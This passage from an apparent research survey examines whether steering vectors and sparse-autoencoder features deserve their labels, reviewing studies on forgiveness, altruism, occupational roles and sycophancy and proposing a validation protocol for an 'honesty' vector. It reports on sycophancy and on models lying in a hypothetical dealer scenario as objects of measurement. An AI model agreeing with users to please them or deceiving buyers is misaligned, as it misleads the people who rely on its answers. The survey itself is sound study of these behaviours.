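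Steering toward forgiveness raised the ratings in every game. But in the Trust Game, the punishment game and the choice of partner, the model's decisions became less forgiving as the steering coefficient increased. Strongly steered responses in the Trust Game often mentioned "rebuilding confidence" and recommended sending around $30 as a careful sign of trust. Unsteered responses more often expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and mentioned what the model might gain by investing.

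A small transfer in the Trust Game could reflect caution about money instead of a grudge, so the game doesn't clearly separate forgiveness from willingness to take risks. Such caution less plausibly explains punishment in the punishment game, because punishing costs the model $5 and earns it nothing.

The prompts suggest one explanation. The forgiving prompts tell the model to "emphasize forgiveness and second chances" and to present past wrongs as "opportunities for growth and redemption". The unforgiving prompts ask for "accountability and natural consequences", healthy skepticism and caution about rebuilding relationships, but not for spite. The contrast is therefore largely between two ways of advising people about broken trust, and talk of "rebuilding confidence" belongs to the forgiving one. None of these prompts asks the model to make a forgiving choice of its own.

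This can't be the whole explanation, because the altruism prompts are also mostly about what to say and recommend, yet the altruism vector changed the model's gifts. Perhaps advice to put others first affects how much someone gives more directly than advice to rebuild trust, since someone can recommend rebuilding trust and still send only $30.

### Why a judge can miss the difference

GPT-4.1-mini rated whole responses, and most of a response is justification. Suppose the model sends $30 in one response and writes a paragraph about second chances, while in another it sends $60 and remarks that the expected return is good. A judge asked how strongly each response expresses forgiveness could reasonably score the first higher, even though the model sent less money, so the score shouldn't be treated as a measure of what the model did.

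The judge also helped select the answers used to build the vector. If GPT-4.1-mini gives high scores to talk of healing and redemption, the answers that pass its filter will contain a lot of it, and the vector will point toward it. Steered responses will then contain more of it and get high scores from the same judge. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity and recommend using human raters or a different model. That would help with biases specific to one judge, but a new judge that read only the prose could still mistake style for conduct. Recording the choice separately, as they did, is safer.

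How much a gap between a judge's ratings and a model's choices matters depends on the trait. Humor and politeness are largely about how someone talks, so a judge's rating may be enough. For honesty, conscientiousness or forgiveness, actions matter more. The study covers one small model in anonymous, mostly one-off games, so it shows that ratings and choices can diverge, but not how often they do.

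The gap also appears without a steering vector. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly increased the agreeableness they reported (regression coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001). It had no detectable effect on whether they gave up their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed (0.03, p = 0.67), though research on people predicts that it should.

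Even without such prompts, only about 24% of the associations between a reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82%. If a persona prompt changes how a model describes itself but not how it behaves, there is little reason to expect a vector made from that prompt to capture the behavior.

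### Changing a single word

Researchers can reduce the problem by changing less between the two prompts. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play the Dictator Game with pairs of prompts that differed in only one word, which made the player either generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1% of its money when generous, 22.1% when selfish and 46.4% with no persona, so nearly all of the contrast came from the selfish prompt. But in Sun and Zhang's study, the unprompted model was close to the selfish end. Two vectors could therefore both be labeled "altruism" even though one represents a departure from the model's normal behavior and the other mostly represents a return to it.

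Zhang and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the contrast, out of more than eight million across the model's layers. Some of these features made words about strategy more likely, such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal", while others did the same for words about feelings, such as "hate", "sad" and "fun". Changing one word had therefore brought in emotional features as well as ones related to the decision.

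To see which of these mattered, the researchers set the features to the values they had under the opposite prompt. Changing the strategy features this way altered the gifts substantially, while changing the emotional features had little effect. A contrast can therefore pick up a property that barely affects the behavior.

The researchers also made a steering vector from 655 of the features and tested it in other games, with no persona in the prompt. In the Trust Game, it raised the average investment from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and the opposite vector lowered it to 2.8%. The original vector hardly changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not just make the model write larger numbers. These results are good evidence for the label because they concern what the model chose rather than how it sounded. But the vector was made from one money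 game and tested mainly in others, so it may not make the model more generous with, say, its effort in an ordinary conversation.

### Style changes without a style ingredient

When a steered model starts to write differently, the vector may not have contained that style. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*. They made contrastive vectors for 11 behaviors, including conscientiousness and the pursuit of wealth, and steered three models toward and away from each. Another model then scored the text on 15 properties, such as formality, ambiguity and use of evidence.

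Steering had a significant effect in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behavior and property. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests that measured it, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Formality and the amount of evidence offered fell more often than they rose. Each test combined steering in both directions, so some of this is probably a general effect of disturbing the model rather than an effect specific to each behavior.

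Adarsh and colleagues also made vectors for several of the style properties and compared them with the behavior vectors. At the middle layers, where they steered the model, the two kinds of vector were almost perpendicular. Similarities appeared only toward the later layers. Much of the change in style may therefore arise as later layers process the added vector, even if the vector itself contained very little style.

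They could often undo a change in style by adding a second vector, which restored the original score in 78% of cases. In about 93% of those, the model still preferred the same option. The 78% is somewhat inflated, because they tried increasing strengths on each text and stopped at the first one that worked. The result still shows that behavior and style are partly separable. But a researcher who wants to know what a vector contains has to examine the vector as well as the text it produces.

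### Taking a vector apart

A sparse autoencoder seems like the obvious tool for this. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why applying an ordinary one directly gives misleading results. They used a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma-2-2B. In simplified form, the encoder computes each feature's value as

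z = max(w · v + b, 0)

where w and b are a list of weights and a constant that the autoencoder learned for that feature. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so b can easily outweigh w · v. For the corrigibility vector, the two most active features had values of 95.04 and 36.34. For a vector consisting entirely of zeros, the same two features came out on top, at 89.06 and 35.94. A list of the top features would have described the autoencoder's constants and said almost nothing about corrigibility.

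Making the vector longer does not fix this. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, which the constants are meant to offset. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes that component, so the constants have nothing left to offset.

The other problem is that the features can't take negative values. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set, so the vector should reduce them, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero. It can also activate a different feature that points the opposite way. For example, one feature was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the vector pointed away from it and partly toward a second feature, which had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first. The second feature then appeared in the results even though it was rarely active on either set. Mayne and colleagues proposed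 running the autoencoder on each set of activations and then subtracting the feature values.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training a new autoencoder on differences between activations. In one experiment, the positive set came from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, and the negative set came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. For each token in the medical answers, they found a token with a similar activation in the general answers and subtracted that token's activation. The subtraction is meant to cancel the word's identity and leave the difference in context.

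They then trained an autoencoder with only 16 features to rebuild these differences as weighted sums. Because the features are learned from differences, they can point away from a concept as easily as toward one. To label a feature, the researchers steered the model with it and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed.

At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, they ended up with four labeled components of the PubMedQA vector:

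- terms for cell signaling and gene regulation
- jargon about medical treatments and procedures
- references to research studies and findings
- discussion of diseases and their complications

References to studies and findings are a way of presenting a subject that the model can also apply to topics unrelated to medicine, so "medicine" does not describe the whole vector, although it is the natural label. In Llama-3.1-8B, one component was just frequent use of the word "patients". A vector labeled "unsafe" also contained components of other kinds.

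The components had more consistent effects than the whole vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered Qwen's answers to 128 general instructions and used a model to identify the most prominent new concept in each answer. With the whole vector, the most common concept was "mouse model", named four times, and the rest ranged from inflammation to the fuel consumed in heavy traffic. With the first component, most of the concepts concerned cell signaling or gene regulation.

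### What the filter removes

Those four components remained after filtering. The researchers dropped features that they couldn't interpret, that reflected noise or subtle changes in style and tone, that had no clear connection to the positive dataset, or that duplicated others. Across two datasets, two models and two layers, they kept between 2 and 7 of the 16 features each time, or 36 out of 128 in total. Yet the autoencoders used between 9 and 14 features to rebuild each original vector, and the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. The labeled components are therefore only some of those needed to account for the vector.

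The filter makes sense for control, where people want to be able to describe the direction they steer with. But an explanation of what a vector contains should include the discarded features, and style and tone are among the things a one-word label is most likely to leave out. It would help to report how much of the original vector each feature accounts for, including the unlabeled ones. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers when they reported the residual that their concepts couldn't express.

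The filter also explains some of the improvement in consistency. When the researchers skipped the autoencoder and put randomly chosen differences through the same filter, at least one passed in seven settings. In five of those, the differences that passed were more consistent than the whole vector. But only 13 random differences passed, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's features, so the autoencoder does add something.

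The labels are less certain. A second training run found broadly similar groups of concepts, but singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, found partly different ones. On PubMedQA, these included climate change and mental health. Language models both wrote and checked the labels, and there were no human labels for comparison. The results are strong evidence that the PubMedQA vector is a mixture, but weaker evidence that these four components are the right way to divide it.

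### A component that many characters share

Mixed vectors are a more serious problem when several of them share a component, because a weighted sum of them can then add a large amount of something that none of the labels describes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found such a component in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and averaged its activations for each role. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these averages.

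Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation. The roles were arranged along the first direction in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles that resemble an AI assistant were at one end, and fantastical characters were at the other. The researchers also computed a direction more simply, by subtracting the average of all the roles from the model's default activation. They call this direction the Assistant Axis, and its cosine similarity with the first direction was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

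The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues used 240 traits instead of roles. "Conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at one end of the first component, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. Vectors for conscientiousness and calm may therefore have a good deal in common, even though the words mean different things. Let u be the shared direction, s₁ and s₂ the amounts of it in two trait vectors, and w₁ and w₂ what remains of each vector. Then

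a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂)u + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

The amount of u, the part the vectors share, depends on both coefficients but isn't named in either label. Suppose the vector for conscientiousness is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for calm is (2, 0, 1), where the first number is the amount of u. Adding one of each gives (4, 1, 1), and u makes up 16/18, or 89%, of the squared length. A reader would see equal amounts of conscientiousness and calm, although most of what the developer added was u, resemblance to an assistant.

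This could affect *Steer2Adapt*, where the prompts for a positive "Neuroticism" coefficient describe someone calm. Han and colleagues used smaller models and did not measure how far their trait vectors lie along an assistant axis. If the vectors for conscientiousness and calm both lie partly along that axis, some of the benefit credited to conscientiousness on coding may come from making the model behave more as it usually does.

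The shared component may also explain some odd side effects. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, the models wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. The grandiose language in Sun and Zhang's games, or the metaphors that Adarsh and colleagues counted, might come from vectors that push a model in the same direction, though this needs checking.

Separate labels can still be useful when their vectors share a component. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models playing roles further from the assistant gave more harmful answers on average, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant on this axis, and models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. That difference must come from the parts of the two vectors that they do not share.

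## Testing whether a direction deserves its name

A vector can contain some style, role-play and general resemblance to an assistant, and still contain enough of the named concept to keep its label. Researchers need a standard of evidence for deciding when it does. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Nobody can observe a person's conscientiousness directly, so a psychologist who writes a questionnaire about it has to show that the answers reflect conscientiousness and not, say, a wish to make a good impression. The degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is named after is called its construct validity.

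### Ideas from psychological measurement

A measure needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives nearly the same result. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high. A measure should also agree with other measures of the same quality, as when a conscientiousness questionnaire matches ratings from coworkers. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Finally, a measure should agree less well with measures of other qualities, especially similar ones, which is called discriminant validity. If the questionnaire matched intelligence scores as closely as it matched coworkers' ratings, we would have reason to doubt that it deserved its name.

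These ideas also apply to vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil had cosine similarities below 0.5, which is rather weak agreement for three measures of one thing. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad built a study around such checks. They made vectors for occupations because developers often assign one to a model. They cite an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which more than 90% specified a role or identity for the model.

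### Six occupations and 90 shared questions

The study covers six roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including a cashier and an athlete. The researchers chose some of the others to be hard to tell apart. A mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much the same things but take different professional stances. The law professor and a general professor share a professional stance but differ in field.

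The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. If the lawyer had answered only legal questions and the athlete only sports questions, their vectors could have differed just because law differs from sport. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's activation under its default prompt from its activation under the role prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each answer fit the role, from 0 to 3, and only answers that scored 2 or 3 counted toward the vector. The role's own field and the other fields got equal weight.

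To measure reliability, they repeated the whole extraction 30 times per role at several temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). They then split the 30 vectors into two random halves and averaged each half. The cosine similarity between the two averages was above 0.99 for every role on both models.

That figure sounds more impressive than it is, because averaging removes most of the noise. If single extractions have an average similarity of c with one another, the averages of two sets of 15 will have a similarity of about

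15c / (1 + 14c)

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be. The least consistent role on Qwen at temperature 1 had c = 0.915, for which the formula gives 0.994, almost exactly the reported value. Because even a mediocre c of 0.5 would give 0.94, the single-extraction figures are more informative. They are also high, at 0.90 or above in every setting. But each repetition used the same role prompts and questions, so these figures are weak evidence of how far a vector would move if someone reworded the prompt.

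The roles were also distinct, since every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. At temperature 1, the angle between the lawyer and law professor vectors was about 50 degrees on Qwen and 37 degrees on Llama. Llama's two vectors therefore have a lot in common, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, but are still easy to tell apart.

To test convergent validity, the researchers made one vector for each role from questions in the role's field and another from the remaining questions. On Qwen, the two kinds of vector had an average similarity of 0.79 when they came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. On Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. One label, Llama's cashier, did badly. At one temperature, its vector from questions outside the cashier's field matched the right role in only 10% of extractions.

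This is a fairly easy test of agreement, since both vectors come from the same role prompt and would share any quirk of its wording. A harder test would compare the lawyer vector with one made from text that real lawyers wrote.

### Representing a role and producing it

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered the models with the vectors and no role prompt. An answer counted as a success if it scored 3 out of 3 for the role and was coherent. To check whether steering just made answers sound more expert in general, the judge scored each answer on all six roles' rubrics and, in a separate test, picked which of the six roles was speaking without knowing the intended one. The table gives the results at the temperature where steering worked best for each model.

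| Measure | Qwen, temperature 1 | Llama, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in success with the role vector | 22.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Change with a random vector of equal size | +2.4 (could be chance) | −0.9 (could be chance) |
| Rise on the role's own rubric beyond the average rise on the other five | 24.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Judge picks the right role, unsteered | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Judge picks the right role, steered | 36.9% | 26.5% |
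| Judge picks the right role, with a role prompt | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Random guessing would pick the right role 16.7% of the time. So on Qwen, the vectors produce the roles they are named after, not just a change of style. Overall, they did about as well as a role prompt, but on questions in the role's own field the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vectors 55.6%. On Llama, steering trailed the prompt by about 20 points and had no detectable effect at higher temperatures. Some of the prompt's advantage in the guessing test arose because prompted Llama named its own role in about a quarter of its answers, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", while the steered model never did.

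Llama's vectors had passed the same tests of stability and separation as Qwen's, so passing those tests doesn't show that a vector will control behavior. To check whether the steering code was at fault, the researchers made a vector for answering in French in much the same way. It produced clean French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers and in none of Llama's, where it changed the language but made the text incoherent. The steering problem in Llama therefore isn't specific to occupations. It may still be specific to the method, since Chen and colleagues steered the same model with persona vectors, which come from two opposed prompts instead of a role prompt and a default.

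Small choices in extraction can greatly affect whether a vector works for steering. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) made vectors for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, varying only which formatting token at the end of the prompt they took the activation from. With the marker that opens the header before the model's reply, they could steer toward about 75% of fears, such as a fear of marriage. With the marker that closes the header, they could steer toward about 10%. For moods, the opening marker worked for 73% and the closing marker for 99%. Success rose to about 95% across all the concepts when they chose tokens by their attention to the concept in the prompt and made two other changes. A researcher who had tried only the closing marker might have concluded that the model has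 no direction for most fears.

A concept can also be present in a form that later layers don't read directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". A small nonlinear network could recover the right answer from the activations every time, but the model's output step, applied early to the same activations, recovered it at most 28% of the time. In the middle layer, the output step recovered nothing, and steering there had no effect. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried 103 combinations of layer and steering strength on Llama, and none raised the average role score, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain that failure.

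Their vectors share a large component, like the character vectors that Lu and colleagues studied. The component along their average direction accounts for 36% to 76% of the squared length of Qwen's vectors, depending on the role, and 65% to 84% for Llama's. When the researchers steered Qwen with each part separately, the role-specific part raised success by 16.9 points and the shared part by only 4.4, even though the shared part was slightly larger as injected. A component can therefore make up most of a vector and contribute little to its effect. Llama's larger shared part might explain some of the weak steering there, because the researchers scaled whole vectors to a fixed size, which leaves a smaller role-specific part. However, they compared the two parts only on Qwen.

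Labeling the vector "law professor" is a claim about both what the role prompt changes in the activations and what the vector will make the model do, and each needs separate evidence. The first claim is well supported on both models, while the second is supported on Qwen but barely on Llama. The effect also varied a lot by role. On Qwen, the specific parts raised success by anywhere from 3.3 to 50.0 points, so success with one label doesn't show that another will work. Nearly all the behavioral evidence comes from one judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The only human check was by one of the researchers, who agreed with that judge on 77.6% of about 50 pairs of answers.

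### Scoring 500 labels at once

Validating six roles took thousands of answers, and a sparse autoencoder may have a hundred thousand features. Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to test labels in bulk. They chose two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models and took 500 concepts per layer from the public labels of autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and texts that didn't.

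The detection score measures how well a direction separates texts that contain its concept from texts that don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberate near misses that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a bank that lends money when the concept is riverbanks.

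The steering score measures whether adding the direction produces the concept in answers to ordinary instructions. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the three ratings combine as

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a direction that makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over can't score well. The steering strength is chosen on half of the instructions and tested on the other half.

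| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear detector | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept in labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature with the public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference between tracking a concept and producing it is even clearer in these averages than in the role vectors. The linear detector detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well. An autoencoder feature chosen for detection steered slightly worse than the one with the public label.

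A program that only counts words scored 0.914 for detection, close to the best methods. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits regularities in machine-written text. Its result also means that a detection score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a direction tracks a concept rather than the concept's typical vocabulary, even when the test includes near misses.

The autoencoders' low detection score seems to be due more to the feature labels than to the features themselves. Using labeled examples to choose each feature, instead of its name, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better feature for a concept than the one named after it. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to automatic labels, which they say tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

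Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabeling features of Gemma-2-9B with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. A feature gets the tag "baseball" if it is active through much of the posts with that tag and not in others. Steering with these features came close to fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, but stayed below prompting. Filtering for features with a strong effect on the output contributed little, so better detection did improve steering here. The result doesn't describe a typical feature, since they kept only the 50 best matches at a time and tuned the strength for each one. The tags may also be easier concepts than the original labels, because prompting improved with them too.

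Vectors trained to steer have improved much more. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trained vectors to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to a model's activations. Those changes are large at some tokens and tiny at others, so the vectors' coefficient varies by token. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma, a difference in means had scored 0.322 and prompting had scored 1.075. One trained vector with a fixed coefficient reached 0.903, and trained vectors at every layer with varying coefficients reached 1.120. The improvement over prompting came from including the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

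Such a vector gets its name from the prompt. If a prompt for "honesty" mainly makes a model apologize and hedge, a vector that reproduces the prompt's effect will do that too. The rule that sets the coefficient at each token also has no labels, as in Hsu and colleagues' method, so it remains unexplained even if the steering score improves.

### Good scores from random networks

Autoencoder features need automatic labels because there are too many for people to read. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Such labels are usually checked by using them to predict where a feature will be active, which is a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines a label's score as the share of new texts for which a language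 model predicts this correctly, so 12 correct predictions out of 15 give a score of 0.80.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured such scores on models that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the activations. Then they used Llama-3.1-70B to label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels. In their main test, Llama sees texts with some words marked and has to classify whether the marked words activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the randomized models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

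The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. A given word starts from the same vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word however little the network has learned. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector as a control, label scores fell to about chance. Features in the random networks were usually active mainly on one or a few words, while features in the trained model became less tied to single words in later layers.

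A label such as "the word 'bank'" can accurately describe a feature in a randomized network. It can also score highly, because the score measures only how well a description predicts the feature's activity, and single words are the easiest thing to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network learned the concept in training or uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting scores for randomized networks and measuring how abstract features are.

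*SAEBench* (2025), a set of autoencoder tests, compared autoencoders for a trained model with a billion parameters to autoencoders for a random version of it. The trained model's autoencoders did significantly better on most tests that use human-chosen concepts. They were especially good at representing a concept with a few features (sparse probing) and at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The random model's autoencoders scored higher on one test, which measures whether changing the features for one concept disturbs that concept's detector without affecting the others.

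The reply has weakened since. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits these tests, using methods that include repeating them with new random seeds and running them on artificial data with known features. The backward test and the misleading-correlation test each failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends dropping both. The advantage in sparse probing is harder to dismiss, but the trained network's activations make that task easier with or without an autoencoder. A linear detector was right 94% of the time on the trained network's activations, compared with 84% on the random network's.

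Randomness in the autoencoder itself is just as hard to detect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for labels against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's facts. But the version with the closest label score to normal is less random than it sounds. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A vector can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

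Features are also much less reliable than the role vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) retrained one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B from different random seeds and found that the runs had only 30% of their features in common. A label on one of the other features may be accurate, but it describes something another run would not have produced.

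Better checks are possible where people have annotated the data. For images with human concept labels, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found several scores that clearly separate trained autoencoders from two controls, untrained autoencoders and random activations. One of these scores fell almost to zero for both controls.

### Knockoffs for spurious features

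Anyone who searches thousands of features for one that tracks a concept will find some that match by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a method from statistics. For every feature, the researcher generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the concept. A classifier then predicts the concept from features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the statistic

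W = |classifier's weight on the feature| − |its weight on the knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with strongly negative W is therefore an estimate of how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. For a limit of 10% false discoveries, one looks for the lowest cutoff t at which

(1 + features with W ≤ −t) / (features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

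Enkhbayar used the 512 most active features of a small model, Pythia-70M, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At a cutoff of 0.158, 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim is too strong, because the test measures what a feature adds to the others and can reject one that tracks sentiment well but duplicates other features. The 10% limit also depends on knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often zero and never negative. A feature that passes could still have the wrong name, since a feature for sarcasm and one for disappointment would both help to sort film reviews. Knockoffs are best for narrowing down the candidates before testing their labels.

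### A protocol for "honesty"

A developer who wants to publish a recipe with a coefficient for "honesty" first needs a definition that distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A reasonable one is that a statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes. To approximate a model's beliefs, the developer can ask it each question many times, giving it no reason to mislead, and keep only the questions it answers consistently, even if the answers are wrong.

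The developer would then make the vector in at least three ways, for example from prompts that describe honest and dishonest characters, from instructions to answer factual questions truthfully or falsely, and from situations where lying benefits the speaker. They would need to repeat each extraction with new samples and with reworded prompts, and use the same three methods to make vectors for rival labels, such as caution. Suppose the honesty vectors from two methods have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the honesty and caution vectors from the character prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Then the extraction method affects the vector more than the concept does, and it is too early to call it an honesty vector.

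Detection should use pairs of texts on which honesty and a rival label disagree:

| Rival label | Texts to compare | Should score higher for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A speaker who is sincerely wrong; a liar who happens to be right | The sincere speaker |
| Talk about honesty | A plain true answer; a lie that opens with "To be completely honest" | The plain answer |
| Bluntness | A tactful truth; a rude lie | The tactful truth |
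| Caution | A confident answer; "I'm not sure" from a speaker who knows | The confident answer |
| Resemblance to an assistant | A truthful pirate; a lying assistant | The pirate |

People should write or check the test texts, and a word-counting program should do no better than chance on them. The developer should also run the same extraction on a network with random weights. If the resulting direction does nearly as well as the original, the texts are too easy. The model's own statements need a separate test, because a direction that detects honesty in a story may not respond when the model itself is lying.

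A steering test should measure a choice that a program can score. For example, the model could play a car dealer who earns a commission and has read that a car's brakes failed inspection, and a buyer could ask whether they passed, yes or no. In half of the trials the brakes should have passed, because a model that always reports a fault isn't honest either. A judge can also rate the accompanying prose, but that rating should be kept separate, because a vector may improve how the model talks without improving how it acts, as the forgiveness vector did. Harmless quiz questions would show whether a negative coefficient produces lies or just mistakes.

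The comparison conditions matter as much as the honesty vector:

- no steering, and a plain instruction to be honest
- 99 random vectors of the same length, which is enough for a p-value of 0.01
- vectors made after shuffling which examples count as honest
- the rival vectors, scaled to the same length
- a vector for something easy, such as answering in French, to confirm that steering works on this model at all

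In a hypothetical test, the dealer lies in 60% of trials without steering, 58% with a typical random vector, 35% with the honesty vector and 40% with the caution vector. Compared with the random vector, the honesty vector reduces lying by 23 points and the caution vector reduces it by 18. Only the 5-point difference between them supports the name "honesty" over "caution".

The developer should write down the expected results and passing scores before running these tests. They should also publish which end of the scale is positive, to avoid the confusion caused by the reversed labels in *Steer2Adapt*. The developer can then choose a name that fits the results. If the vector separates the pairs of texts but doesn't change what the dealer says, it can serve as a detector of honesty but not as part of a weighted mix. If it reduces only lies about brakes, "admits faults in cars" would be a more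 accurate label.

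## One behavior change, several possible mixes

A direction can be labeled correctly and still be only one of several that would produce the same change in behavior. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) found such a case with sycophancy. They steered two models toward roles such as skeptic and devil's advocate, using vectors that Lu and colleagues had made without any sycophancy data. Each vector is the model's average activation in the role minus its average activation as the default assistant. For comparison, they made a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

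The test consisted of 300 philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion. The model had to choose between two answers, and the researchers measured

sycophancy score = log p(answer matching the user's opinion) − log p(other answer)

Without steering, Gemma-2-27B had an average score of 1.01 and chose the user's answer about 60% of the time. Qwen3-32B had an average score of 3.00 and chose it 84% of the time. The table shows how steering changed both measures.

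| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, score | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, away from sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three roles averaged 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma's score and 98% on Qwen's. The Gemma result is more convincing, because random vectors there had a standard deviation of only 0.15, and even the weakest role was about 2.5 standard deviations beyond their average. On Qwen the standard deviation was 0.91, and the strongest role was only 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. The targeted vector did only about one standard deviation better than random vectors at its own coefficient, so matching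 it on Qwen doesn't show much.

Agreeable roles did not have the opposite effect. Steering Gemma toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator changed the score by between −0.05 and +0.10. Qwen already agreed so often that it had little room to become more sycophantic. Adding the "scientist" and "contrarian" vectors reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, subtracting them reduced it. The Qwen result is odd, because pushing a model away from being a contrarian should make it agree with users more.

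Every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the targeted vector, so less than 3% of each role vector's squared length lies along the targeted direction. Kelkar and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a small component can have a large effect in later layers.

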